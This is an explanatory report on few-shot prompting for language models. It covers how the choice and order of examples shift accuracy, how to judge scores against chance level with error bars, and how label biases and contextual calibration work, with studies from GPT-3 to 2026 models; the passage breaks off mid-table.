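# Choosing and cleaning the examples in few-shot prompts, and how poor ones make a language model look no better than chance

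## Few-shot prompts and what a chance-level score means

A few-shot prompt is a piece of text that shows a language model some worked cases of a task and then gives it a new case to handle. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use a small one that sorts film reviews by sentiment:

```
Input: Subpar acting.     Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.    Sentiment: Positive
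Input: Amazing.           Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are examples, which papers also call demonstrations, exemplars or shots. Each pairs an input with its output to show the task. The last line is the test item, the new case that the model must answer. The model continues the text after the final colon, and the correct continuation is "Positive". The prompt doesn't state the task, so the model must infer it from the examples.

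This is a two-shot prompt because it has two examples. A k-shot prompt has exactly k examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none and relies on an instruction, such as a request to label the review positive or negative. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, write the general case as C = {I, S, x_test}, where I is the instruction, S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)} is the example set and x_test is the test item. This notation doesn't specify the order of the examples, which matters because a model reads its prompt from left to right. Putting "Beautiful film." first makes a different prompt from the same example set, and a set of four examples can be ordered in 24 ways.

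The examples come from a larger collection of labelled cases, called the example pool. Even a pool of 1,000 labelled reviews allows 999,000 different two-shot prompts with the same layout, counting each order of the same two examples separately.

Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task by adjusting its weights on thousands of labelled cases. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as GPT-3 could read at once. They called this in-context learning, and left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. They drew the examples at random from the task's training data, and for most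 tasks drew a new set for each test item. This method, random selection, is the baseline for every cleverer one. Where they could, they chose the number of examples, k, using a development set of labelled cases kept apart from the test items. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, compared 30 models using five-shot prompts throughout.

### Two ways to score an answer

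A language model's direct output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One way to score the sentiment prompt is to look up the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" after the final colon and choose the more probable label. If the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, the program records "Positive", even though the model might have written something else if it had generated text freely.

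Labels longer than one token need a little more arithmetic. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop a widely used evaluation library, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and a candidate answer y with tokens y₁ to y_m,

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1}),

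and the program picks the candidate with the highest total. Every extra token adds a negative number, so the raw total tends to favour short answers. A common remedy is to divide by the answer's length, as Brown and colleagues did for most tasks. On three sets of exam questions they instead divided the answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question.

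The alternative is to let the model write its answer. Zhao and colleagues had it produce the most likely token at each step until it reached a line break. A program then looks for the final answer in that text, often with a pattern-matching rule, which is called answer extraction, and compares it with the correct one. Generation suits tasks with no fixed list of answers, such as translation or arithmetic, and is closer to how people use these systems. However, the program can mark a correct answer wrong if it appears in an unexpected form.

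Which method researchers use depends partly on the model's stage of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities is more common during pretraining, and exact matching of generated text is standard afterwards. The choice also depends on access, because many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a set of three-option mathematics questions, ranks answers by probability for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones. A gap between an open-weight model and a closed one may then come partly from the difference in scoring.

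### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a base model only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with good responses, often with human ratings as feedback. A base model given "Is this review positive or negative? Amazing." may well continue with a second review or the next question of a quiz, because such text often follows a line like that. Solved examples in the prompt rule out most of those continuations.

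Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. Without examples, the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be one word, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are equally good English. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 72.5% with one. With several fill-in-the-blank examples, which indicated that the answer was a single word, it scored 86.4%.

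More recent work on small base models supports the same conclusion. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters in four languages to find which evaluation set-ups gave the most informative scores, meaning scores that rise as training proceeds, differ clearly from chance and rank the models consistently. Five-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts on those criteria in 70% of paired comparisons. This does not mean that accuracy rose 70% of the time.

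An instruction-tuned model can usually identify the task from a plain request, so the examples only need to show details such as the exact labels and the layout of the answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) links zero-shot ability in particular to fine-tuning with human feedback.

### Chance level

Chance level is the score expected from guessing. If the guesser picks evenly among m possible answers, chance level is 1/m, which is 50% for the sentiment task and 25% for a four-option exam question. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that this holds whether or not the correct answers are balanced, because an even guess has a 1/m probability of being right on every item.

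An unbalanced task needs a second reference point besides 1/m. Suppose 80 of 100 messages are ordinary and 20 are spam. Guessing each label half the time scores 50% on average, but a program that always answers "ordinary" scores 80% without reading the messages. A model that scores 78% is therefore far above 1/m but hasn't shown that it can tell spam from ordinary messages. For such tasks, a better baseline is the share of the most common label. Another option is a measure that weighs the labels equally, which can give a much lower score than accuracy does. On CommitmentBank, a three-way test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 reached 75.6% accuracy but only 52.0 on an F1 score that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

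Random guessing scores near zero on free-text tasks, since a random string almost never matches a translation or a five-digit sum. When a model generates its answers to multiple-choice questions, its accuracy can also fall below 1/m, because it may write something that doesn't count as an answer. Comparing the probabilities of the allowed labels always yields one of them, so a model with no useful information about the answer tends to score around chance.

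Qian and colleagues consider a rescaled score that puts tasks with different chance levels on one scale. The score is (y − b)/(1 − b), where y is the accuracy and b is the chance level, with negative values set to 0. Chance-level accuracy becomes 0 and perfect accuracy stays at 1. An accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.25 on a two-option task and 0.5 on a four-option one.

### How far from chance is far enough

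A model that guesses on two-choice items can score above or below 50% by luck. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, whose spread depends on the number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong items as √(s(1 − s)/n), and the usual 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Setting s to the chance level gives the range of scores to expect from guessing. For 100 two-choice items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers score between 40% and 60%.

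| Test items | Standard error, two options | Usual range of guessers | Standard error, four options | Usual range of guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36–64% | 6.1 points | 13–37% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40–60% | 4.3 points | 17–33% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 45–55% | 2.2 points | 21–29% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47–53% | 1.4 points | 22–28% |

Brown and colleagues ran into this problem on the third round of ANLI, a hard three-way inference test with 1,500 development items. The formula gives 1.2 points, which matches their estimate. All models smaller than the full GPT-3 scored about 33%.

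Noise can also make an able model look like it is guessing. A model whose true accuracy is 60% will score 59% or less on 100 items nearly half the time, which is within the range that guessing can produce. A near-chance score on a small test therefore doesn't rule out a weak but real ability, and the only remedy is to use more test items.

The textbook interval is slightly too narrow on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), nominal 95% intervals on 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model gets every item right. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software provides. To compare a score with guessing, one can use the binomial distribution directly instead of an approximation. A guesser gets 58 or more out of 100 right about 7% of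 the time, and 60 or more about 3% of the time.

Two common situations make the real uncertainty larger than the table suggests. First, test items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, so they are not independent evidence. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Second, someone choosing examples may try many prompts and report the best score, which should then be compared with the best score from equally many random guessers. Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of 10 guessers on 100 two-choice items will score 57.5% on average. They also searched 200 example sets for each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best score beat the ordinary chance level in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those it was lower than the best score expected from 200 guessers.

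### What a near-chance score can mean

If the test is large and the score is still about 50%, there are four broad explanations, and more than one can apply.

1. The model lacks the ability.
2. The model favours one label whatever the test item, a tendency known as label bias. On a balanced test, answering "Positive" every time scores exactly 50%. (Calibration, in the sense used here, means correcting the model's answer probabilities for this.)
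3. The examples convey the wrong task or the wrong type of input. If the sentiment prompt had the labels A and B, its two examples would fit "negative or positive", but they would fit "about the acting or about the film" equally well.
4. The scoring misreads the output, for instance by comparing the probabilities of answer letters that the model has not learned to use.

Only the first describes what the model can do under any prompt, yet it is the one people tend to infer from a table of results.

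GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples on WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success, and the model also did comparatively poorly on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They drew new examples for each test item, so one unlucky set of examples cannot explain the score. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a missing ability than a single failed prompt would be, but they don't rule out a label bias that persisted across all the phrasings.

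Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, scored about as well as guessing on two multiple-choice benchmarks when it had to answer with a letter. When they read its outputs, they saw that it was failing to follow the task and answer format. It could score well on questions from one of the benchmarks in a different format. They observe that if the letter format had been the field's only standard, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless and spent a long time fixing the wrong problem.

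A good score is therefore stronger evidence than a bad one about what a model can do. One good score is enough to show that the model can do what the test items require, provided that the prompt does not give away the answers, the model did not memorise the items in training, and nobody picked the prompt by its score on those same items. A bad score under one prompt shows only that this prompt, with these examples and this scoring, did not draw out the ability. To claim that the model lacks the ability is to claim that no reasonable prompt would draw it out. Liang and colleagues similarly warn that models that do poorly under their standard prompts may do well in other contexts.

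The binomial standard error estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of test items under the same prompt. It does not include the variation from using different examples in the prompt.

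## How much scores change with the examples and their order

To measure how much scores vary, researchers keep the model, layout and test items fixed and change only the examples or their order. Some report the gap between the best and worst accuracy, and others report the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts. The two measures are not directly comparable. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 24 orders lie about four standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 2 points goes with a gap of about 8 points.

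### History: GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2021–2022

The largest changes were reported for GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 two examples from SST-2, a balanced set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. The model scored 88.5% with the negative example first, but 51.3%, about chance, with the positive example first. They then drew ten random sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 orders. Reordering alone could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, which was close to the best known result at the time. Accuracy also varied widely between example sets under every prompt layout they tried.

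They also ran five random example sets on each of a wider range of tasks. On SST-2 with four examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.6% with a spread of 3.3 points, while the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1% with a spread of 10.2 points. Size didn't help as much on CommitmentBank, where the largest model's spread was 19.4 points with four examples and still 11.3 points with eight.

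Scores also varied on tasks with free-text answers. When asked to copy the departure date from a flight request after seeing a single example, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% with a spread of 28.8 points, while a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 97.9% with a spread of 0.6. On another task, copying a film director's name, the 13-billion-parameter model's spread fell from 21.4 points with one example to 0.5 with eight. Each example set appeared in only one arbitrary order, so these spreads combine the effects of selection and order.

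In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of order by running one set of four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, in all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders scored above 85% and others about 50%. Good orders didn't transfer between models. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version.

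An order that works well on one model may not work well on another. Rankings of the orders by accuracy on the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. The sequence of labels (for example, two positives followed by two negatives) that worked well on one model didn't transfer to others either.

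The correlation of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. In Lu and colleagues' main results, the 175-billion-parameter model had a spread of only 0.6 points on SST-2. They used 256 test items, so one item is worth 0.4 points. When orders differ by only an item or two, their ranking is mostly noise and will not correlate with any other ranking. The 37-point drop between the two GPT-2 models is stronger evidence.

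The same results show why a small spread on one task is a poor guide to the spread on another. On Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the 175-billion-parameter model had a spread of 7.3 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter model had a spread of only 2.9 points, but it averaged 49.1%, and its scores varied little because they were close to chance under most prompts.

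### Why reordering cannot rescue every example set

In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) tested whether finding a good order could fix any example set. They used 30 random sets of four examples and a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. On each of four classification tasks, the best and worst sets were more than 30 points apart. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the worst set scored 10.0%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

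They then tried all 24 orders of each set on 100 validation cases and used the best one, which raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Even with the best orders, accuracy on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% across the sets, and on TREC, 9 of the 30 sets did worse than the average for random examples.

For this model, some example sets had no good order, so the choice of examples mattered separately from their arrangement. If every set had a good order, this search would have brought all 30 sets to a similar level. A hundred validation cases are too few to identify the best of 24 orders, but picking a slightly worse one might lower the score by several points, far less than the 47-point gap on AG News. Zhang and colleagues later trained a policy for choosing examples.

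They also ran five example sets on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Ada and Babbage. On AG News, the spread was 17.5 points for Ada and 14.0 for Babbage, both larger than GPT-2's 9.3. On SST-2, Babbage averaged 92.2% with a spread of 2.7 points.

### Selection and order compared in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change with the choice of examples and with their order. They tested 14 open-weight models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For each model and task, they ran 10 example sets in 10 orders each and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 test items. Classification prompts had twice as many examples as the task had labels, and mathematics prompts had eight.

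An order has to mean the same thing for different example sets if one is to hold it fixed. They therefore sorted each set into a default order, by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to every sorted set. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy of set i under shuffle j, the two measures are

order spread = average over the 10 sets of SD(aᵢ,₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀)

selection spread = average over the 10 shuffles of SD(a₁,ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ)

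where SD is the standard deviation. The order spread shows how much accuracy moves when the examples stay the same and their order changes. The selection spread shows how much it moves when the shuffle stays the same and the examples change.

Across all models and tasks, the selection spread averaged 2.25 points, about 14% more than the average order spread of 1.97. On classification tasks, the selection spread was on average 1.09 times the order spread. On the two generation tasks, both sets of mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.46, so the choice of examples mattered more relative to their order.

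Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as selection, but a ratio near 1 can also mean that the sets are about equally good on average and differ mainly in which orders work best for them. Suppose set A scores 90% under one shuffle and 60% under another, while set B scores 60% and 90%. Both sets average 75%, so neither is better overall, yet the two measures are large and exactly equal. The higher ratio on mathematics problems is better evidence that some sets are better than others whatever the order.

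The effect of order also varies by model and task, which the averages don't show. The order spread was below 1.5 points in just over half of the 105 combinations of model and task, but above 4 points in 13 of them. Larger models were usually less sensitive to order. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, the spread fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. However, some of the larger and newer models were exceptions.

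| Model | Task | Order spread | Selection spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DBPedia (14 topics) | 8.8 points | 13.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | DBPedia | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | MMLU | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | DBPedia | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | MMLU | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Gemma-3 27B was among the steadiest models on DBPedia and the least steady on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse. A model's sensitivity measured on one task may therefore not hold on another.

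Some of a 2-point spread is noise from the limited number of test items. Suppose the model gets 100 of the 500 items right half the time under any order. Those items alone would produce a spread of 1 point. A second experiment by Li and colleagues helps separate noise from real differences. They tried 128 random orders, picked the one with the highest accuracy on development cases, and measured it on the test items. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, the average order scored 32.6% and the chosen one 63.7%, so the difference was real and very large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model averaged 65.8%. The chosen order scored 66.9% and the best order in hindsight 69.6%, so most of the best order's apparent advantage didn't carry over from one set of cases to another.

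Other recent measurements are both above and below these averages. In *OptiSeq*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) tested all six orders of three examples on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy varied by about 17 points on classification tasks and about 12 points on tasks where the model had to write a sequence of software calls to fulfil a request. These effects are large, but the classification tasks had four to six labels, so three examples could not include every label.

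By contrast, *D.Va* (2025), which presents a method for choosing examples, reports that order had almost no effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was between 75.2% and 75.4% for ascending, random and descending orders of the chosen examples. This shows that large order effects aren't inevitable when the examples are chosen carefully. Order could still matter for that model, because an average can hide opposite changes on individual tasks or test items.

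### Adding examples one at a time

The experiments so far fix the number of examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, varied both the number and the order. They drew 20 random examples, shuffled them, and measured accuracy with none, then with the first, then with the first two, and so on up to all 20. They repeated this for 20 shuffles of each of five separate draws, which gave 100 sequences for each model and task. Monte Carlo sampling estimates an average from random draws, which is necessary here because 20 examples have far too many possible orders to test. The eight models are older than the paper, and the largest is Llama 2 13B from 2023.

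Averaged over all sequences, accuracy rose mostly within the first eight examples and then levelled off, which agrees with earlier advice to use four or eight. In individual sequences, however, accuracy rose and fell erratically all the way to 20 examples, and the best number could be anywhere in that range. The average shows what to expect from a random prompt, but not how many examples to use from a particular set.

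The effect of the first example was especially unpredictable. On nearly all models and tasks, a one-shot prompt could score well above or well below the zero-shot prompt, depending on which example it contained. Earlier work had suggested that one example generally beats none. A comparison that tests only one example can make one-shot prompting look better or worse than zero-shot by luck.

Schoch and Ji then tried using their measurements to pick better examples. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, they averaged Llama 2 13B's accuracy for each example across the shuffles. They built one set from the six examples with the highest averages, relative to the others in the same draw, and another from the six with the lowest. Both sets were much less sensitive to order than random examples. The high-scoring set also consistently beat the zero-shot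 prompt, but random examples beat the high-scoring set when the prompt had more than one example.

Choosing examples with good average records was not enough to make a good set, but this result covers one model and one task, and Schoch and Ji don't establish its cause. They suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Another possible explanation is that averaging over many different companions favours examples that do little harm in any set over examples that work very well together.

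### Small instruction-tuned models in 2026

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew ten random subsets of examples and compared prompts with 0 to 15 examples. They didn't vary the order within a subset.

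In each model's best set-up, the choice of example subset had a negligible to moderate effect on scores. The 95% intervals for the average of ten subsets imply a spread of about 0.7 points for Gemma 2 9B on MNLI, a three-way test with the answers entailment, neutral and contradiction. For Llama 3.2 3B, the implied spread is about 4 points on MNLI and nearly 6 on SciTail, which uses science questions. These figures are of the same order as those of Li and colleagues, though they come only from each model's best set-up.

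When the prompt contained a single example, the example's label often affected scores. Three of the five models, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, did best on all three tasks when the example was a case of entailment, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. The label had no significant effect on Mistral 7B's scores on any task.

Scores changed most with the number of examples. Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 50.8 on MNLI with no examples. With one example, its predictions collapsed to a single label, and it did not recover with up to five. With eight, its results depended heavily on which subset of examples was used. With 15, it scored 80.6, almost level with the much larger Gemma 2 9B. A researcher who tested it only with five examples would probably have concluded that Phi-4-mini couldn't do three-way inference. Its predictions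 did not collapse this way on QNLI, so neither the model nor the number of examples explains the failure by itself.

### Comparing old and new spreads

The 39-point gap from 2021 is the difference between the best and worst scores, while the 2-point spread from 2025 is a standard deviation. The results also differ in model, task and number of examples, so they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. AG News allows a fairer comparison, because Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used it with eight examples.

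| Study | Model | Examples | Spread across example sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 2.7B | 4 | 8.3 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 7.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 175B | 4 | 10.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 8 | 6.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 8 | 1.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 0.8 |
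| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 nano | 8 | 3.0 |

Newer models are often steadier than older ones of similar size, as Qwen2.5 3B shows, but not always. Gemma 2B, released in 2024, was nearly as unsteady as GPT-3 2.7B. The largest GPT-3 with eight examples had a slightly smaller spread than GPT-5 nano, but GPT-3's spread was four times as large with four examples. The number of examples can therefore matter as much as the model's generation.

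Scores vary partly because small random sets often have unbalanced labels. Zhao and colleagues didn't balance the labels in the sets behind these figures. On a task with two equally common labels, one in eight random sets of four examples contains only one label. On AG News, fewer than one in ten sets of four contains all four topics. Later experiments with two examples per label exclude the worst of these sets, which reduces the measured spread even if the model is no better at using examples.

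The spreads are also rough estimates. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 10 points from five example sets is compatible with a true spread of about 6 to 29 points. With ten sets, the range is about 7 to 18. Small differences between rows of the table therefore mean little.

Scoring may also account for part of the change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) re-examined two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with differently worded prompts. Accuracy varied much less between wordings when another language model judged the answers, so the paper attributes the earlier variation largely to the evaluation method rather than the models. This conclusion about wording may not extend to examples, but it is a reason not to credit every reduction in spread to better models.

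Typical spreads on standard tasks are now around 1 to 3 points for models with a few billion parameters or more, well below most of the early four-shot figures. But for a particular model and task, the spread can still be as large as it was in 2021.

### Where large swings persist and what remains untested

Large swings still appear mainly in small models, in prompts with few examples, and on particular tasks that are hard to predict. They also appear when the examples are long worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer, and ran each set in five random orders. With 32 solved geometry problems as examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22.2%, with a spread of 8.1 points across the orders. Qwen2.5 14B had a spread of 0.9 points on the same task with the same number of examples.

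The choice of examples also matters in some applied work. *TraceLLM* (2026) studies requirements tracing, in which a model links software requirements to related documents. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 across five random draws of examples, each run five times to allow for randomness in the output. Some draws clearly beat the zero-shot prompt.

There is little evidence on larger commercial models. *S-GRADES* (2026) tested three models on scoring student essays, using three random draws of examples, and measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect. The spread across draws was 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.010 for GPT-4o mini and 0.011 for Llama 4 Scout, with average agreement of about 0.94 to 0.95. This suggests the examples hardly mattered, but three draws can easily miss a bad set, and essay scoring is only one task, on which all three models already did well.

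Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) later tested two newer small models, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B, along with the older Llama 3.2 3B, using 0 to 32 examples. Its results show how accuracy changes with the number of examples, but not how much accuracy varies when the number stays fixed and the examples or their order change. None of the studies that crossed example sets with orders included a leading commercial model from 2026, so the small spreads in mid-sized models are indirect evidence about the largest ones.

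## Why a poor example set pushes accuracy to chance

A model can tell positive reviews from negative ones and still score 50% on a balanced test. This happens when the examples raise the probability of one label for every test item, so the model gives nearly every item that label.

In an invented case, a model reads some examples and then classifies 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. It gives the positive reviews probabilities of 0.72 to 0.95 for "positive", and the negative reviews 0.52 to 0.68. The scoring program picks the more probable of the two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Every review is above 0.5, so the program records "positive" 100 times and is right 50 times. A threshold of 0.70 would get all 100 right, because the model ranked every positive review above every negative one.

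It helps to write the score as log-odds, which are 0 when the two labels are equally likely:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s(x) + b

Here p is the probability of "positive", s(x) is the evidence from test item x, and b is a shift that the prompt adds to every item. If b is larger than the evidence against "positive" in every review, the total is above 0 for all of them. In the invented case, b is about 0.85. Subtracting it leaves 2.10 for the review that scored 0.95 and −0.77 for the one that scored 0.52, so the two get different labels.

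Real prompts behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues found that, under one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave high probabilities for "Positive" to many negative reviews. With the best threshold, 0.68, accuracy was 94%. That figure measures how well the model separated the reviews, but a user without labelled cases to find the threshold couldn't count on reaching it. The predicted labels were also very unbalanced under most of the failing orders that Lu and colleagues examined.

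Replacing 0.5 with another fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) varied the threshold for two models under four prompts each. Changing only the threshold could lower accuracy from near the best known results to chance, and the range that worked differed between prompts and between models.

### Three sources of the shift

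Zhao and colleagues traced the shift in GPT-3 to three biases.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the label most common among the examples. A prompt with one example is the extreme case, because only one label appears. On DBPedia, the 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% accuracy with no examples and 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the label of its only example.

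Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came first and a negative one last, the model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of the reviews, so recency can matter more than how often an answer appears in the examples.

Common token bias is a tendency to produce words that were frequent in the training data. On DBPedia, which has the same number of items for each topic, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 predicted a label correlated with how common the label's name is on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

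These biases can add up or cancel out. The two-example prompt described earlier did well in one order and scored close to chance in the other. The model may already have been biased towards "Negative", in which case ending with the positive example would offset that bias and ending with the negative one would add to it. Recency alone doesn't explain the difference, since both orders end with a label that the model could repeat.

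The same biases affect generated answers. LAMA is a fact-retrieval test in which the model completes statements such as where a person was born. With four examples, 50.2% of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. In a separate calculation over three example sets, the model gave each example's answer too often, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points from the first example to the fourth.

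### Label bias in newer models

Majority label bias has become weaker in some models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, measured how strongly the majority label among four examples affected predictions on SST-2. The effect was smaller in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

The effect hasn't disappeared, though. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text on two medical tasks, spotting malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. With the number of examples fixed, the models gave the positive label more often as its share of the examples rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear.

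The bias can also be stronger toward one label than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, a model that marks another model's answers. It judged the same 200 answers each time, and only its four examples changed. Human annotators, with another language model settling disagreements, accepted 56.5% of the answers. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", the judge accepted 86.0%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7. With three "No" examples and one "Yes", it accepted 58.0%, close to the human rate.

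Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so extra "No" examples must first cancel that lean. The pattern also appeared on a second dataset. But they tested only one example set with each skew, and the set with three "Yes" examples also had a different mix of question types, which may explain some of the 30-point rise.

A model with label bias can still score a respectable accuracy on an unbalanced test. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort students into two learning styles, "sensing" and "intuitive". With examples in the prompt, it identified 112 of 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. That is 73% accuracy, slightly less than it would have scored by always answering "sensing", and the average of the two classes' accuracies is 49%. On another pair of styles, adding examples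 reversed the direction of GPT-4o's bias. These counts don't show whether the labels, order or content of the examples caused the changes.

Balancing the labels doesn't always prevent the problem. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and three diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one set-up, the prompt contained eight reviews, alternately positive and negative, ending with a negative one. Llama 3 labelled 91% of a balanced set of 200 test sentences "positive", and Qwen3.5 labelled 88% "positive". Majority label bias can't explain this because the prompt's labels were balanced, and recency bias would have pushed the answers towards "negative".

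The words used as labels strongly affected the models' answers. When Guo and Yuan kept the sentences but replaced the labels with "strong" and "weak", all five models gave the two answers about equally often. With "circle" and "square", all five gave "circle" every time in the eight-example test.

Much of this bias is present before the model reads any examples. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and label pair where predictions collapsed to one label, the model already favoured that label with no examples. Word frequency was a poor predictor of which label the model favoured. Among 14 collapsed cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the model favoured the more common word in only 7. Common token bias may therefore depend on more than word frequency.

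These results come mostly from one prompt layout, and small details of the layout matter. In an earlier version, Guo and Yuan left a space after the final "Answer:", which changed the direction of the bias.

### Contextual calibration

If the examples shift every item's probabilities in the same way, one can estimate the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues do this with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases beyond the examples:

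1. Keep the examples exactly as they are, but replace the test item with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. An unbiased prompt would give each label the same probability.
3. For each real test item, divide each label's probability by its content-free probability.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

The chosen label is the y that maximises p(y | x) / p(y | content-free input). For the two-example prompt at the start of this report, GPT-3 gave the content-free input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three such inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a masked word.

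Suppose that "N/A" gets 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative" in the invented case. These are the calculations for the reviews at the ends of the two ranges:

| Review | Probability of "positive" | Divided by 0.7 | Probability of "negative" | Divided by 0.3 | Label after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 0.95 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 0.17 | Positive |
| Least positive | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.93 | Positive |
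| Least negative | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 1.07 | Negative |
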